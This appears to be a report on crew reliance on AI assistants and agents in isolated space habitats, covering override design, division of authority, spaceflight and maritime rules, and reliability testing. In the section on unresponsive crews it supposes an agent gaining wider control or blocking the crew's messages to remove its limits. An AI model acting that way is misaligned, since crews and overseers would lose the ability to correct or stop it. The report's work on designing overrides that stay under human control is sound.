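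Crews can also learn from experience to rely too little on the system. A crew can come to ignore an assistant that is often wrong, just as it can with frequent false alarms.

### What isolation adds

Fatigue could make crews rely too much or too little on the system. A tired person may accept a diagnosis because checking it is hard work, or may dismiss a correct warning to go back to sleep. According to *Astronauts Struggle with Finishing Tasks on Mock Space Missions*, eight HERA crews completed the tasks that researchers were studying only 20% to 60% of the time, on missions that included sleep deprivation, noise, vibration and delayed communication. The figures do not show how much each of these contributed, or how well the same people would have done when rested.

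An isolated crew has nobody on board who can take a fresh look at a problem. When something goes wrong on the space station, a new shift of controllers can examine it without having worked on it all night. On the way to Mars, all four astronauts may have read the same diagnosis from the assistant, in which case their agreement is not much better evidence than one person's opinion. If there is time to consult Earth, the crew should send the readings and its own observations first and the assistant's diagnosis separately, so that controllers can reach their own conclusion before seeing the assistant's.

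The gap between training and use can also be long. Someone who last practised a repair a month before launch and needs it in the thirtieth month of the mission has gone more than two and a half years without it. An assistant that displays each step can partly make up for the lost skill, but a person who has forgotten how the equipment works will find it harder to notice that a step is wrong.

Experiments can't reproduce the fear people feel in a real emergency. Selva pointed out that nobody is allowed to raise the carbon dioxide level in HERA, so participants always know that their lives are not at stake. People in real danger might question the assistant more carefully than they do in a study, or they might accept its first answer.

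### Companions that also give instructions

A crew may depend on an AI system for company as well as advice. Xygkou-Tsiamoulou, Covaci and colleagues (2026), in *COSMIC*, describe a conversational companion for isolated crews that combines a language model with an animated face whose expressions match the tone of the conversation. It remembers earlier events and personal disclosures, so that the user comes to feel a shared history with it. COSMIC can also lead a meditation or guide a crew member through a simulated spacewalk.

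The researchers hope that combining emotional and practical support will build trust, but the combination makes it harder for crews to rely on the system appropriately. An astronaut who has confided in the companion every evening for a year may be more likely to trust its advice about a valve, although its emotional support is no evidence that its technical advice is sound. She may also feel disloyal when she overrules it.

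There is little sign of such an attachment so far, but also little data. The pilot results come from users at an analog station, and the paper does not state how many there were. The averages and standard deviations in one questionnaire exactly match what whole-number ratings from five people would produce. Users rated the companion 4.4 for friendliness, 1.4 for seeming real and only 2.2 for trustworthiness, though their answers to a separate questionnaire showed moderately positive trust.

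Average loneliness fell from 40.4 before the mission to 36.6 after it, and average stress fell from 18.4 to 17.0. Both changes are smaller than the ordinary differences between users. Because the pilot had no comparison group, the improvement may have come from the companion or from the mission ending.

The planned study is larger, with up to 30 crew members talking to COSMIC for at least 20 minutes a day, but will last only 14 days, less than 2% of a three-year mission. It will compare them with crews from earlier missions instead of assigning people to groups at random, so differences between missions could affect the result. Xygkou-Tsiamoulou and colleagues also intend to measure the bond between crew and companion in future evaluations.

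Harmony is a language model intended purely for technical help. In *Human-AI Interaction in Space*, Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu (2025) had seven analog astronauts try it over four sessions, in an ordinary setting and at the Mars Desert Research Station, and asked about their experience as users. The study is useful because it follows the same people from an ordinary setting into an isolated one. But their reported experience does not show whether they would catch the assistant's mistakes. A better test would include some wrong answers and count how often people followed them in each setting.

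Keeping the companion separate from the system that diagnoses faults would reduce the risk. The companion could have a different name and voice, and no part in recommending repairs. The crew would still know that both were software, but their trust in the diagnostic system would have to be based on how often it was right about equipment.

### Practising without the assistant

Regular drills with the assistant switched off are the most direct remedy for skill decay. A two-hour drill each month would give every astronaut 36 practice sessions in three years and take a crew of four 288 person-hours in total. That is much more practice than each astronaut would get from the two hard faults in the earlier example. The crew would have to diagnose each simulated fault from raw readings and a paper chart, then carry out as much of the repair as was safe.

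Switching the assistant off during drills prepares crews to work without it, but not to handle its confident mistakes. Some drills should also include false diagnoses. For example, the assistant might report that pump A has failed and give a persuasive explanation, while a temperature reading on another page shows that the pump is working. Crews would learn what a mistake looks like and which evidence reveals it.

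Such drills have to be clearly separate from normal operations. If the software sometimes showed false diagnoses without notice, a crew could dismiss a real one as a test. The drills should also vary in timing and content, unlike those on the Deepwater Horizon.

Nobody yet knows how often an isolated crew would need to practise. Lopez-Francos and colleagues suggest testing their prototype in long habitat simulations such as NASA's Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog, and they list trust and decision quality among the things to measure. Researchers could also use a long simulation to measure skill decay, by comparing how well the same people diagnose faults unaided at the beginning and end.

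### The crew's diagnosis first

Crew members can also write down their own diagnosis before they look at the assistant's. This gives them practice and makes agreement between the two more informative.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the crew identifies the right cause 70% of the time and the assistant 80%. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent and that each mistake is equally likely to be any of four wrong causes.

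| | How often | Chance the assistant is right | Chance the crew is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 57.5% | 97% | 97% |
| They disagree | 42.5% | 56% | 33% |

When the crew and the assistant independently reach the same diagnosis, the crew can act on it with some confidence. When they disagree, the assistant is more likely to be right than the crew, but there is an 11% chance that both are wrong. The crew should then look for more evidence instead of arguing about whom to believe. If the crew had seen the assistant's diagnosis first and adopted it, their agreement would not be evidence that it was right, and the chance of being right would be 80%.

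The benefit shrinks if the person and the assistant make the same mistakes. A faulty sensor can mislead both, as the rise in cabin pressure misled controllers in 2015. People also become attached to their own ideas, and an astronaut who has just written down "faulty sensor" may reject a correct diagnosis of a clogged filter. It might help to have one crew member make the first diagnosis and another compare it with the assistant's.

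Making their own diagnosis before reading the assistant's takes the crew time, which they don't have during a fast leak or a fire. In those emergencies they should first carry out the prepared response and reach safety. Once they are behind a closed hatch, they can make their own diagnosis before anyone reads the assistant's.

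## Human override and the division of authority

A crew can act on its own diagnosis only if it has the authority to do so and a control that works. Mission planners have to arrange both for each action before launch. They might let an AI agent run the cabin fans by itself but not let it operate the ammonia valves.

### Four ways to share a decision

An automated system and a crew can share a decision in four ways, which differ most in what happens when nobody answers.

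| Arrangement | What the system does | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends an action, which a person carries out | Nothing happens |
| Consent | Prepares an action and carries it out once a person agrees | Nothing happens |
| Veto | Announces an action, waits, and carries it out unless a person objects | The action goes ahead |
| Act and report | Acts at once and tells the crew afterwards | The action has already happened |

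A crew of four is often asleep, busy or behind a closed hatch, so silence is common. If the system can only advise or must wait for consent, the crew may miss an action it needs when nobody responds. If the crew instead holds a veto, the system carries out whatever it proposes unless someone objects, even if nobody heard the announcement.

Whether the system should ask for the crew's consent or act unless they veto depends on how soon harm would occur, whether the crew can undo the action, and what information the crew has that the system lacks. Asking for consent is pointless if the harm would come before anyone could reply. Relying on a veto is risky when nobody can undo the action. If the crew can see or feel something that no sensor measures, the system should ask them first when there is time.

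| Problem and action | Time to effect | Can the crew undo it? | What the crew may know | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow leak: close a hatch to locate it | Hours to months | Yes, while the pressures are still close | Who is inside, and who has opened a valve | Consent |
| Fire: stop the fans | Seconds to minutes | Yes, once the fire is out | Little at first | Act and report |
| Suspect sensor: switch to the backup | Often hours | Yes | Whether someone has knocked the backup loose | Veto |
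| Drug dose: give an injection | Minutes to days | No | How the patient looks and feels | Advice |

Each division of authority applies to a single action rather than a whole emergency. Software that stops the fans immediately during a fire should still need the crew's consent to flood the module with carbon dioxide, because the crew must first make sure no one is inside. After switching to a backup sensor, the system should keep showing the original sensor's reading, which may be correct.

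A veto is real only if the system waits long enough for someone to use it. Let H be the time the crew needs to notice the announcement, understand it, decide and object. Let T be the time left before irreversible harm, and a the time the action takes to work. The wait, w, then has to satisfy

H ≤ w ≤ T − a.

If the crew needs 5 minutes to object, the harm is 40 minutes away and the switch to the backup sensor takes 1 minute, the system can wait between 5 and 39 minutes before acting. If the harm is only 4 minutes away, no wait works, because the system would act either before anyone could object or too late to prevent the harm. Under the test for pre-authorising actions, it should then act at once if the action is reversible. If the action is irreversible, planners have to redesign the equipment or accept one of the two risks.

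### When an override arrives in time

An override works only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time to effect.

The time for a human override starts when the system makes its mistake, and the time to act includes the time valves and motors take to respond.

Suppose a false smoke alarm makes the software stop the fans in the 25-cubic-metre module where four people are sheltering. Carbon dioxide would take about five and a half hours to reach 2%, a cautious limit because lasting harm would take longer. Now suppose the software wrongly detects an ammonia leak and vents an external cooling loop. After 90 seconds, the loop would have lost too much ammonia to work again. The 90 seconds and the human response times below are invented for illustration.

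| | Fans stopped by mistake | Coolant vented by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 10 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Understand | 20 minutes | 60 seconds |
| Decide | 5 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Act | 5 minutes | 25 seconds |
| Total | 40 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Time to effect | 5.5 hours | 90 seconds |

In the fan case, the crew has almost five hours to spare, but only if somebody is awake. If all four sleep for eight hours and no carbon dioxide alarm wakes them, the gas will pass the limit long before anyone uses the switch. The override therefore has to include an alarm that can wake the crew.

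In the venting case, a working override button could still be useless because the crew might not understand the situation in time. Training might cut the time they need to understand it from 60 seconds to 20, but that would leave only 10 seconds to spare, and someone in the next module could use those up reaching the button. It makes more sense to require consent before the software vents anything.

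Engineers can also give people more time by making machines move more slowly. Suppose an uncrewed freighter is approaching a habitat at speed v from a distance d and fails to brake. If the crew can order it to brake with a deceleration b, they have

d/v − v/(2b)

seconds in which to give the order. From 150 metres, with a deceleration of 0.05 metres per second squared, they have 20 seconds if the freighter is approaching at 3 metres per second and 140 seconds if it is approaching at 1. Cutting the speed to a third gives them seven times as long.

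*NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA, 2023) is the agency's safety standard for spacecraft that carry people. It requires that when an uncrewed spacecraft manoeuvres close to a crewed one, the crew be able to monitor its path and at least tell it to stop, continue or break away. These commands are simple enough to give quickly, but they must still reach the uncrewed spacecraft in time.

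### What an override needs physically

An override command has to reach the equipment without passing through the system the crew is trying to stop. If a faulty computer closes a valve, an "open" button that sends its request to the same computer may do nothing. A separate switch and cable to the valve's motor would still work if they don't share a power supply with the computer. NASA warns that cutting one conduit can disable even backups of different designs if it carries power to all of them.

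Sharing a computer can be costly. Suppose the automation issues a harmful command on one mission in ten, and the override fails 2% of the time for unrelated reasons. The crew would then fail to correct a harmful command on 0.2% of missions. But if a fifth of the harmful commands come from a computer fault that also blocks the override, the figure becomes

0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 2.2%,

about eleven times as high.

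The crew also needs evidence that doesn't come from the AI agent. According to NASA's standard, people can't control a spacecraft safely without tools such as telemetry, displays, instruments and windows. If the agent writes the only summary of the cooling system, the crew can judge the agent only by what it reports. A pressure gauge connected directly to the pipe lets them check the summary.

The override also needs a safe state to put the equipment into. Eurasia Review argues that this state depends on the mission and its phase. For example, it is safe to stop the cabin fans during a fire, but they need to run when carbon dioxide is building up. A single "safe" button would put the fans in the wrong state in one of these cases unless a person or reliable software chose between stopping and running them.

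A safe state can also leave the crew with a new problem. If the Soyuz capsule's main attitude control fails, it can still return to Earth using a backup mode called ballistic entry. According to NASA's standard, a system failure put the capsule carrying the space station's Expedition 6 crew into this mode. It landed short of its target, and the recovery teams had no accurate position for it, so the crew had to survive on its own until help arrived. Engineers later added a location system, which worked when another capsule made a ballistic entry at the end of Expedition 15.

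The crew should be able to switch off one automated function without losing the rest. Vera calls this "autonomy inhibition" and lists it among the capabilities that crews still need for Mars. Engineers have to decide what takes over when each function is switched off. A heater might go back to a thermostat and a fan to a fixed speed, while a valve stays where it is. If the crew switches off an AI agent, the conventional fault software beneath it should keep running.

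The override must also be simple enough for a person to operate. A person can open a single valve, but probably could not operate each of the valves that meter propellant to an engine. NASA's standard suggests a throttle instead, which turns one hand movement into many valve movements. An override for life support might similarly offer a single "maximum cooling" command, which fixed conventional software would translate into 30 separate valve commands.

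Prompt feedback matters because people tend to press a button again when nothing seems to happen. According to NASA's guidance on crew interfaces, a response within 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, and one within a second doesn't interrupt a person's train of thought. If the same button switches an agent off and on, a second press could restart the agent just after the crew had stopped it. Separate "off" and "on" buttons avoid this.

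People sometimes press buttons by accident. NASA requires spacecraft to tolerate at least one accidental action by an operator without a catastrophe, even after a single system failure. A cover over the switch helps prevent accidental presses, but engineers should include the time it takes to lift the cover when they measure how long an operator needs to act.

### What the spaceflight rules require

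NASA's human-rating standard requires the crew to be able to "manually override higher level software control and automation", such as automated aborts and configuration changes. The requirement applies only when the change to manual control "will not cause a catastrophic event". A catastrophic event is one that kills or permanently disables someone, or an unplanned loss of a major part of the spacecraft that could do so.

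The published file gives an approval date of 12 December 2023 but is still labeled an unapproved draft. NASA's software handbook repeats the override clause without that label and lists it as part of the baseline version. NASA moved the requirements unchanged from an earlier document.

The exception makes sense when a person can't take over safely. During the first part of a launch, for example, the standard does not require manual steering, because the rocket must follow such a narrow path that steering by hand would gain nothing. The standard also requires software to start an abort automatically when it detects that the rocket is about to fail, because there is no time to ask a person. The crew and ground controllers must be able to start an abort as well, since they will probably have more data than the automatic system.

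For AI agents, the exception could remove most of the protection. Suppose an agent gradually takes over a habitat's air, power and cooling and adjusts them together hundreds of times an hour. A crew of four could not do that work by hand, so switching to manual control might be catastrophic, and under the exception an override would no longer be required. The more work the agent took over, the weaker the crew's right to stop it would become. Engineers can avoid this by letting the crew switch from the agent to simple fixed controls, which might waste power but would keep everyone alive.

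The rule for steering a spacecraft is stricter than the general rule. Except during the early part of a launch, the crew must be able to control the spacecraft's path and orientation by hand. NASA considers an independent flight control system the most robust way to provide this. At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass the automatic guidance and command the flight controls directly. Choosing from a menu of options in the guidance software does not count as manual control. By the same reasoning, a crew that can only choose among an agent's three repair plans does not have an override.

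In March 2026, NASA's Office of Inspector General reported that NASA and SpaceX disagreed on whether the company's lunar lander was meeting the manual control requirement. The requirement lets the crew override automated systems during the descent, according to the auditors, as quoted by the journalist Leonard David. ArcaMax quotes the auditors as calling manual control part of "an essential crew survival strategy" and adds that decisions about the controls of Blue Origin's lander were still to come.

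The disagreement matters more on the Moon than in Earth orbit. According to the same audit, NASA has no way to rescue astronauts stranded in space or on the lunar surface, so a crew could not count on rescue if the automatic landing system failed. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* also reports a concern that the uncrewed demonstration flights do not follow the principle of "test like you fly". An override that nobody has tried under realistic conditions may not work when a crew needs it.

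A separate document, the *NASA Spaceflight Human-System Standard*, covers the equipment that crews use. NASA (2026) approved its latest revision on 14 July 2026. Its chapter on crew interfaces includes a section on automated and robotic systems, in which NASA replaced 10 requirements with 14 new ones in September 2023. The 2025 and 2026 revisions list no material changes to these, so the requirements predate systems such as AMAIA, whose language model chooses its own tools.

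### The code for autonomous ships

Shipping has gone further than spaceflight in writing rules for vehicles that may operate without a crew. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships, usually called the MASS Code. It took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory (U.S. Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code*, 2026).

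Under the IMO's code for autonomous ships, the master, or captain, keeps overall responsibility at all times, "even if not on board the ship", according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The code can also cover ships with people aboard. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, an analysis of the draft text, explains that coverage depends on whether the ship operates remotely or autonomously, not whether it has a crew.

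An isolated habitat could borrow the idea that one named person is always responsible, but that person has to be in the habitat, at least for any decision that can't wait. A master ashore can direct a ship while the link works, but a director on Earth could not do this for a crew at Mars because each exchange may take 44 minutes.

The IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version of the code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. The IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations thought this schedule unrealistic and suggested 2036. The IMO wants to collect experience with the voluntary code first, but its working group ran out of time to design that trial phase and left it for December 2026.

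The report also leaves much undecided about the people who would take control, and requiring someone to be in charge does little good if that person doesn't know how to take over. It lets each country's maritime authority consider applying the existing training and watchkeeping standards to staff in remote operations centres, but does not require this. Delegations wanted the trial phase to examine the skills masters and remote operators need, and their roles and responsibilities.

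### When taking over makes things worse

An override can prevent an accident when the automation is wrong but can cause one when the automation is right. NASA's standard gives crews control partly because they often improve how a system performs, but it also requires protection against their mistakes.

Suppose software shuts down pumps 200 times, and 10 of the shutdowns are mistakes. The crew overrides 8 of the 10 wrong shutdowns but also 10 of the 190 right ones, so it causes more errors than it corrects. The overrides do more good than harm only if

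8 × harm from a needless shutdown > 10 × harm from preventing a needed one,

which means that a needless shutdown has to be more than 1.25 times as harmful. That may be true of a pump that cools the only life-support computer. It is unlikely for a pump that would destroy itself by running dry when a spare is available.

An override can also stay in place for years, as the bypass on the Deepwater Horizon's control panel reportedly did. A habitat's software should display every active override and regularly prompt the crew to check whether they still need it. But it should not end an override by itself, because someone may have switched off a fan to reach inside it.

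NASA's standard justifies automatic launch aborts by the short time between a failure and its effects. This is a stronger argument for automation than the survival of two Soyuz crews, which the standard also cites. Those crews survived catastrophic launch failures because their spacecraft had a robust abort system. That is good evidence for having a way to escape, but it doesn't show whether software or a person should start the abort.

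### Disputes between people, Earth and the system

Mission planners have to decide whose command counts when people disagree. If two astronauts give a pump opposite orders, software that always obeys the latest command could switch it on and off repeatedly. One possible rule is that anyone in the crew may put equipment into its agreed safe state, but only the commander may take it out again. This lets a junior crew member stop a dangerous action without waiting for permission. The rule depends on choosing the right safe state for each piece of equipment, because some pumps are safer running than stopped.

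When the commander and Earth disagree, controllers may have more expertise, but the commander has newer information and should therefore have the last word on anything that may change within one round-trip communication delay. Earth can keep the last word on slower decisions that affect the whole mission, such as whether to use a propellant reserve. Before the Sun blocks contact for two or three weeks, the two sides have to agree which of Earth's powers pass to the commander and when they return to Earth.

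If the system disagrees with the commander, it should present its evidence once, briefly, and then obey. Repeated warnings would use up time the crew needs to act. A few commands, such as opening a hatch into a vacuum while somebody nearby has no spacesuit, deserve a stronger barrier. But a lock that relies on one pressure sensor could trap people if the sensor failed, so the crew would need a mechanical gauge and a manual release.

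Requiring two people to approve a dangerous command reduces the risk of a rash decision, but it would also prevent one conscious astronaut with three injured crewmates from giving the command. Planners could drop the second approval when nobody else responds, provided that the system first tries to reach the others and records the attempt.

### When nobody can answer

The crew needs a line of succession, because the commander can fall ill. Whoever is next in line needs the same access codes and must have practised using the same controls.

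An agent that can only advise the crew or act with their consent cannot help if the whole crew is unconscious. NASA's standard requires a crewed spacecraft to perform life-sustaining functions without help from Earth. The agency's software handbook adds, in its guidance on that requirement, that designers should consider an absent or incapacitated crew. Mission control could take over some functions remotely near Earth, but at Mars its commands could arrive too late.

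The system must also determine whether the silence means people are in danger, since they may be asleep or the intercom may have failed. It could sound an alarm in every module, ask for a single button press, and wait for a time that depends on how fast the danger is growing. If nobody responds, it could start protective actions that planners approved for this situation, such as restoring the normal oxygen supply.

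An AI agent should not gain general control of the habitat when the crew doesn't respond. Otherwise, a broken intercom could remove every limit on the agent, and so could the agent itself by blocking the crew's messages. Any extra authority it gains should cover only a short list of actions that are easy to reverse, and should end as soon as a person replies. Conventional software that the agent can't change should check that each action is on the list and that no one has replied.

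A crew that can answer but can't think clearly is harder to deal with than one that can't answer at all. People who are short of oxygen may feel well and reject a correct warning. The system can't safely treat disagreement as a sign of confusion, because it could then dismiss anyone who noticed it had made a mistake. It is better for the crew to agree before launch that everyone will put on an oxygen mask when the pressure falls below a set level, and that nobody will override the alarm until they have done so. Putting on a mask takes seconds and does little harm if the warning is false.

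### Who answers for a death

Suppose an agent recommends closing a valve, the commander approves, and an astronaut dies because the agent identified the wrong valve. The commander gave the order, but engineers designed the agent, managers accepted it for the mission, and someone may have mislabeled the valve in a database.

UiT's *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* separates the master's operational responsibility for the ship from the accountability of those who design, deploy or operate its software, and both of these from legal liability. The code for autonomous ships deals mainly with operational responsibility and leaves civil and criminal liability open.

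Space law has a similar gap. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space and requires them to authorise and continuously supervise companies' activities there. Eurasia Review notes that Article VI does not prescribe how an autonomous system should work. It also does not divide blame between a commander and a programmer.

Whatever the law decides, it would be unfair to blame people for failing to use an override that could not have worked. The commander in the venting example needed 120 seconds and had 90, so those who let the software vent without consent should be held responsible for that loss. If the crew had five hours and a clear alarm but ignored a stopped fan, they would be largely responsible. The override condition therefore helps determine who is accountable as well as whether the design is safe.

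Investigators can apply this test only if they have a detailed record. Eurasia Review proposes linking every autonomous choice to the rule, sensor data, software version and resources that justified it. For a shared decision, the record should also show what was on the crew's screen and how long they had to respond. If the screen showed the wrong valve number, investigators couldn't learn that from a log that contained only "commander approved".

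### Settling authority before contact is lost

The main argument for settling authority in advance is that people make better rules when they have time. Before launch, engineers, doctors and the crew can debate for months about when to close a hatch or use the last of an antibiotic. In an emergency, the crew may have only seconds to decide, and Earth may be out of contact. An agreement also means the crew won't have to work out who is in charge during the emergency.

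Eurasia Review proposes that each mission carry a precise mandate stating the limits of its route, the permitted types of action, the scientific priorities, the reserves the system may not touch, how it may recover from problems, and which decisions need new approval. For example, a rover that loses track of its position may resume its route once approved checks have re-established where it is, but may not enter an unassessed area. In a habitat, a similar mandate might let software move water between tanks but not draw on a ten-day reserve.

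Nobody can list every emergency in advance. A mandate written before 2015, for example, would not have covered the computer failure behind the space station's false ammonia alarm. Eurasia Review accepts that a system can follow its rules perfectly and still have the wrong rules for the flight. Narrow permissions may also cause a spacecraft to miss a rare event that it could have observed, or make a habitat wait for consent to a harmless repair.

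Planners can partly make up for gaps in the rules by deciding who has authority when no rule applies. In those cases, the agent could gather information but would need consent for any operational action, while the commander could go beyond the written rules and explain the decision to Earth later. Planners can also restrict an agent's permissions when the conditions that justified them change. For example, an agent allowed to switch between two cooling pumps should lose that permission when one pump fails, because a mistake could then stop all cooling.

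This still assumes that someone notices when a situation falls outside the mandate. The 2015 alarm appeared to fit the software's rule exactly, and people on the ground had to question it. An isolated crew therefore needs the authority to declare that a rule does not fit, even when the software reports that it does. That declaration should suspend the agent's permission to take operational actions but leave the alarms and prepared emergency responses running in case the crew is wrong.

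## How much testing would justify dependence

Mission planners need to know how often an agent is wrong before they can sensibly decide what it may do on its own. For urgent anomalies, measuring this by counting the agent's mistakes in a real habitat would take centuries.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose an agent handles n urgent anomalies without a failure. If its true failure probability is p and the anomalies are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Engineers can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below p once this chance has dropped to 5%, which takes

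n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

anomalies. The last column below uses the space station's average of 1.7 urgent anomalies a year.

| Failure probability to rule out | Anomalies needed, with no failures | Years of operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 176 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | about 880 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 1,760 |

The middle row shows the failure rate at which an agent would have a 1% chance of failing at least once in three years. If the agent fails once during testing, the test must run longer, covering 473 anomalies instead of 299, to support the same claim.

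Car makers can shorten the wait by running many cars at once. Strigini (2021) cites an estimate by RAND, an American research institute, that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show that they cause only about one death per 100 million miles. A hundred cars could drive that far in 12.5 years if they never stopped. Operators could collect 299 anomalies from a hundred identical habitats in less than two years, but nobody plans to build that many.

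The formula also assumes that anomalies are independent. Ten leaks caused by one bad batch of valves are closer to one trial than to ten. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, analysed a safety system for a nuclear power plant and concluded that assuming independence can make failure-free tests look far more reassuring than they are.

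Simulation is much faster than testing in real operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to test software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. They got more than a million years for a flight control system that receives ten inputs a second, and 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second.

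An agent that handles urgent anomalies is also rarely used. If each simulated anomaly took 10 minutes, one computer could run 2,995 of them in 21 days. One expert working full-time would need about 25 weeks to judge the answers at 20 minutes each. That is feasible, but making the simulated anomalies resemble real ones is much harder.

### What each kind of test could rule out

The table shows, for each test, how high an agent's failure rate could still be, at 95% confidence, if it made no mistakes.

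| Test | Trials | Failure rate it could still have |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years beside the station's controllers | 17 | 16% |
| Replay of the station's urgent vehicle faults | 33 | 8.7% |
| One staged fault a week in a 378-day simulated mission | 54 | 5.4% |
| All the multi-step missions in EVA-Bench, a spacewalk benchmark | 135 | 2.2% |
| Three weeks of simulated faults | 2,995 | 0.1% |

The tests with the most trials are the least realistic, so planners need several kinds of test. They can't simply add the trials from different kinds together.

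### Injecting faults

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a fault, in a simulator or on real equipment, and watch what the system does. Unplugging a real data unit can reveal side effects that the simulator's programmers forgot, but engineers can repeat a hull puncture a few thousand times only in a simulator.

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) compared fixed robot procedures with a system called AKR. In AKR, a large AI model plans the response to a new situation, while fixed rules define the classes of action and what counts as evidence. With the fixed procedures alone, the robot completed none of seven missions that involved unexpected problems. Each time, it stopped and requested a new procedure. Stopping is sensible when only a robot is at risk, but not when a crew is losing air.

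Engineers then revised the procedures and tried six of the missions again. One set of procedures completed four after 39 minutes of engineering work. The other, which also used planning software, completed all six after 224 minutes and 14 corrected errors. When a robot's arm missed a reset button, a revised procedure repeated the same press, whereas AKR's model had the robot park elsewhere or stow its arm before pressing again.

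This is encouraging evidence that a model can handle small variations that nobody wrote a rule for, but there were few tests. Six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%, and the engineers had seen the problems before they revised the procedures. AKR had 48 basic runs over 16 missions. Even if all 48 had succeeded, its failure rate could have been as high as 6%, and repeated runs of one mission provide less evidence than runs of different missions.

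### Replaying old anomalies

Engineers can also give an agent the recorded telemetry from a past anomaly and compare its diagnosis with what people eventually found. These faults are real but few. A perfect score on the station's 33 urgent anomalies could rule out failure rates above 8.7%. Adding Apollo's 35 would lower that limit to 4.3%, though faults in a 1960s spacecraft may not be relevant.

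A language model may also have read about the anomaly during training. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from three companies on 568 forecasting questions, then repeated its analysis on 414 of them because the models might have already seen some of the answers. Books and news reports describe the false ammonia alarm of 2015 in detail, so replaying it would partly test the model's memory. Engineers could change the names, the readings and the ending, but the result would be closer to a simulation.

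A recording also can't show what would have happened if people had acted differently. If the agent would have switched off another pump, the recorded temperatures no longer apply, and somebody has to calculate new ones. Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe the same problem with cars in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. If a car brakes and nothing happens, that doesn't prove it needed to brake.

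They also show that records with too little detail can lead even an assessor who tries to be cautious to dangerously overestimate software's reliability. In one example, software makes 50,000 decisions and four errors, two of them false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four errors" would not show whether all four were missed dangers. In a habitat, those errors could be anything from four false alarms that wake the crew to four undetected leaks.

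*Toward an Earth-Independent System for EVA Mission Planning*, by Li and Whittle, recounts how two Apollo 14 astronauts looking for a crater with only a paper map got lost and tired, and turned back about 40 metres from its rim. According to *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations*, from the University of California, Davis, AI agents developed by researchers there reproduced key functions of Mission Control in a reconstruction of the mission's spacewalks. The university gives no error rate, and one reconstruction could not establish one.

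### What EVA-Bench measures

The same group, BXS-Lab, built *EVA-Bench*, a benchmark of 651 tasks about spacewalks, based on 84 NASA documents. In 516 of them, the model answers a single question. The other 135 are multi-step missions in which the model uses simulated tools, such as suit telemetry or an abort command, while the test introduces faults.

Software marks the answers by comparing them with reference answers, and another language model, rather than an expert, judges doubtful cases. For a mission, half the score depends on success and the rest on following procedures, replanning and handing over information. The software then multiplies the score by 0.9 for a minor safety violation, 0.3 for a major one and 0 for a critical one.

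Averaging scores across missions can hide the result that matters most to a crew, though this scoring method is sensible for a single mission. A model that completed 99 missions perfectly and scored zero on the hundredth because of a critical violation would average 99%.

UC Davis reports that the models were good at finding procedures but significantly worse at planning several steps and handling contingencies. The nine models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, and newer ones may do better. Higher scores might not reflect greater ability, though, because the questions and answers are public and developers could train on them, even by accident. BXS-Lab itself warns that a high safety score does not mean a model is safe for real operations.

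Expert marking would catch errors that automatic matching misses, but it is slow. Physicians graded NASA's medical assistant on only three cases. Even if it had handled all three perfectly, its failure rate could still have been 63%.

### A year in a simulated Mars habitat

Analog missions test the crew and the system together over months, while the crew is tired and has real chores to do. In NASA's second year-long Mars simulation, CHAPEA 2, which ended on 31 October 2026, four volunteers spent 378 days in a habitat of about 160 square metres in Houston. NASA's *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (2026) reports that they maintained the habitat, grew crops, went on simulated Marswalks and operated a drone and a rover, with a communication delay of up to 22 minutes each way. Other accounts give 44 or 45 minutes each way, but these are probably round-trip figures.

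The closest thing to a test of autonomy came when the crew went two full weeks without outside communication, as if the Sun were between Earth and Mars (Texas Public Radio, *They spent more than a year inside a NASA hangar in Houston*, 2026). *Second CHAPEA Crew Begins Extended Mars Habitat Mission at NASA Johnson* (Oxford, 2025) listed potential equipment failures among the challenges the mission would study.

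NASA does not appear to have published any results on autonomy. Researchers still had two weeks of debriefing to do when the crew came out. Shortly before the mission ended, NASA (2026) wrote only that some of the data could help it foster autonomy and build decision-support systems. NASA mentions no AI agent in its accounts of the mission, so even the full results may be of little use in judging whether to depend on one. The medical officer, Ellen Ellis, said the most important thing she had learned was that a future Mars crew needs "a highly integrated ground team".

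The next simulation could begin in August 2027. If researchers staged one serious fault a week, they would need between five and six missions of this length to reach 299 trials. Even then, the trials would not be independent, because a crew that has dealt with twenty staged faults learns to expect more.

Li and Whittle propose a more gradual plan for testing their spacewalk assistant. They would start with computer simulations, then give volunteers staged problems under a communication delay, with and without the assistant. After an outdoor test, they would move to established analog habitats. One of their targets is "near-100%" compliance with safety rules. They would need to specify a figure, because demonstrating 99.9% compliance takes much more testing than demonstrating 99%.

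### Running silently beside controllers

Researchers can also test an agent in a real habitat through silent running. The agent receives live telemetry and records what it would recommend, while human controllers do the work without acting on its advice. Researchers then compare its recommendations with what the controllers did. The faults are real and new, so the model can't have been trained on them, and its mistakes harm nobody.

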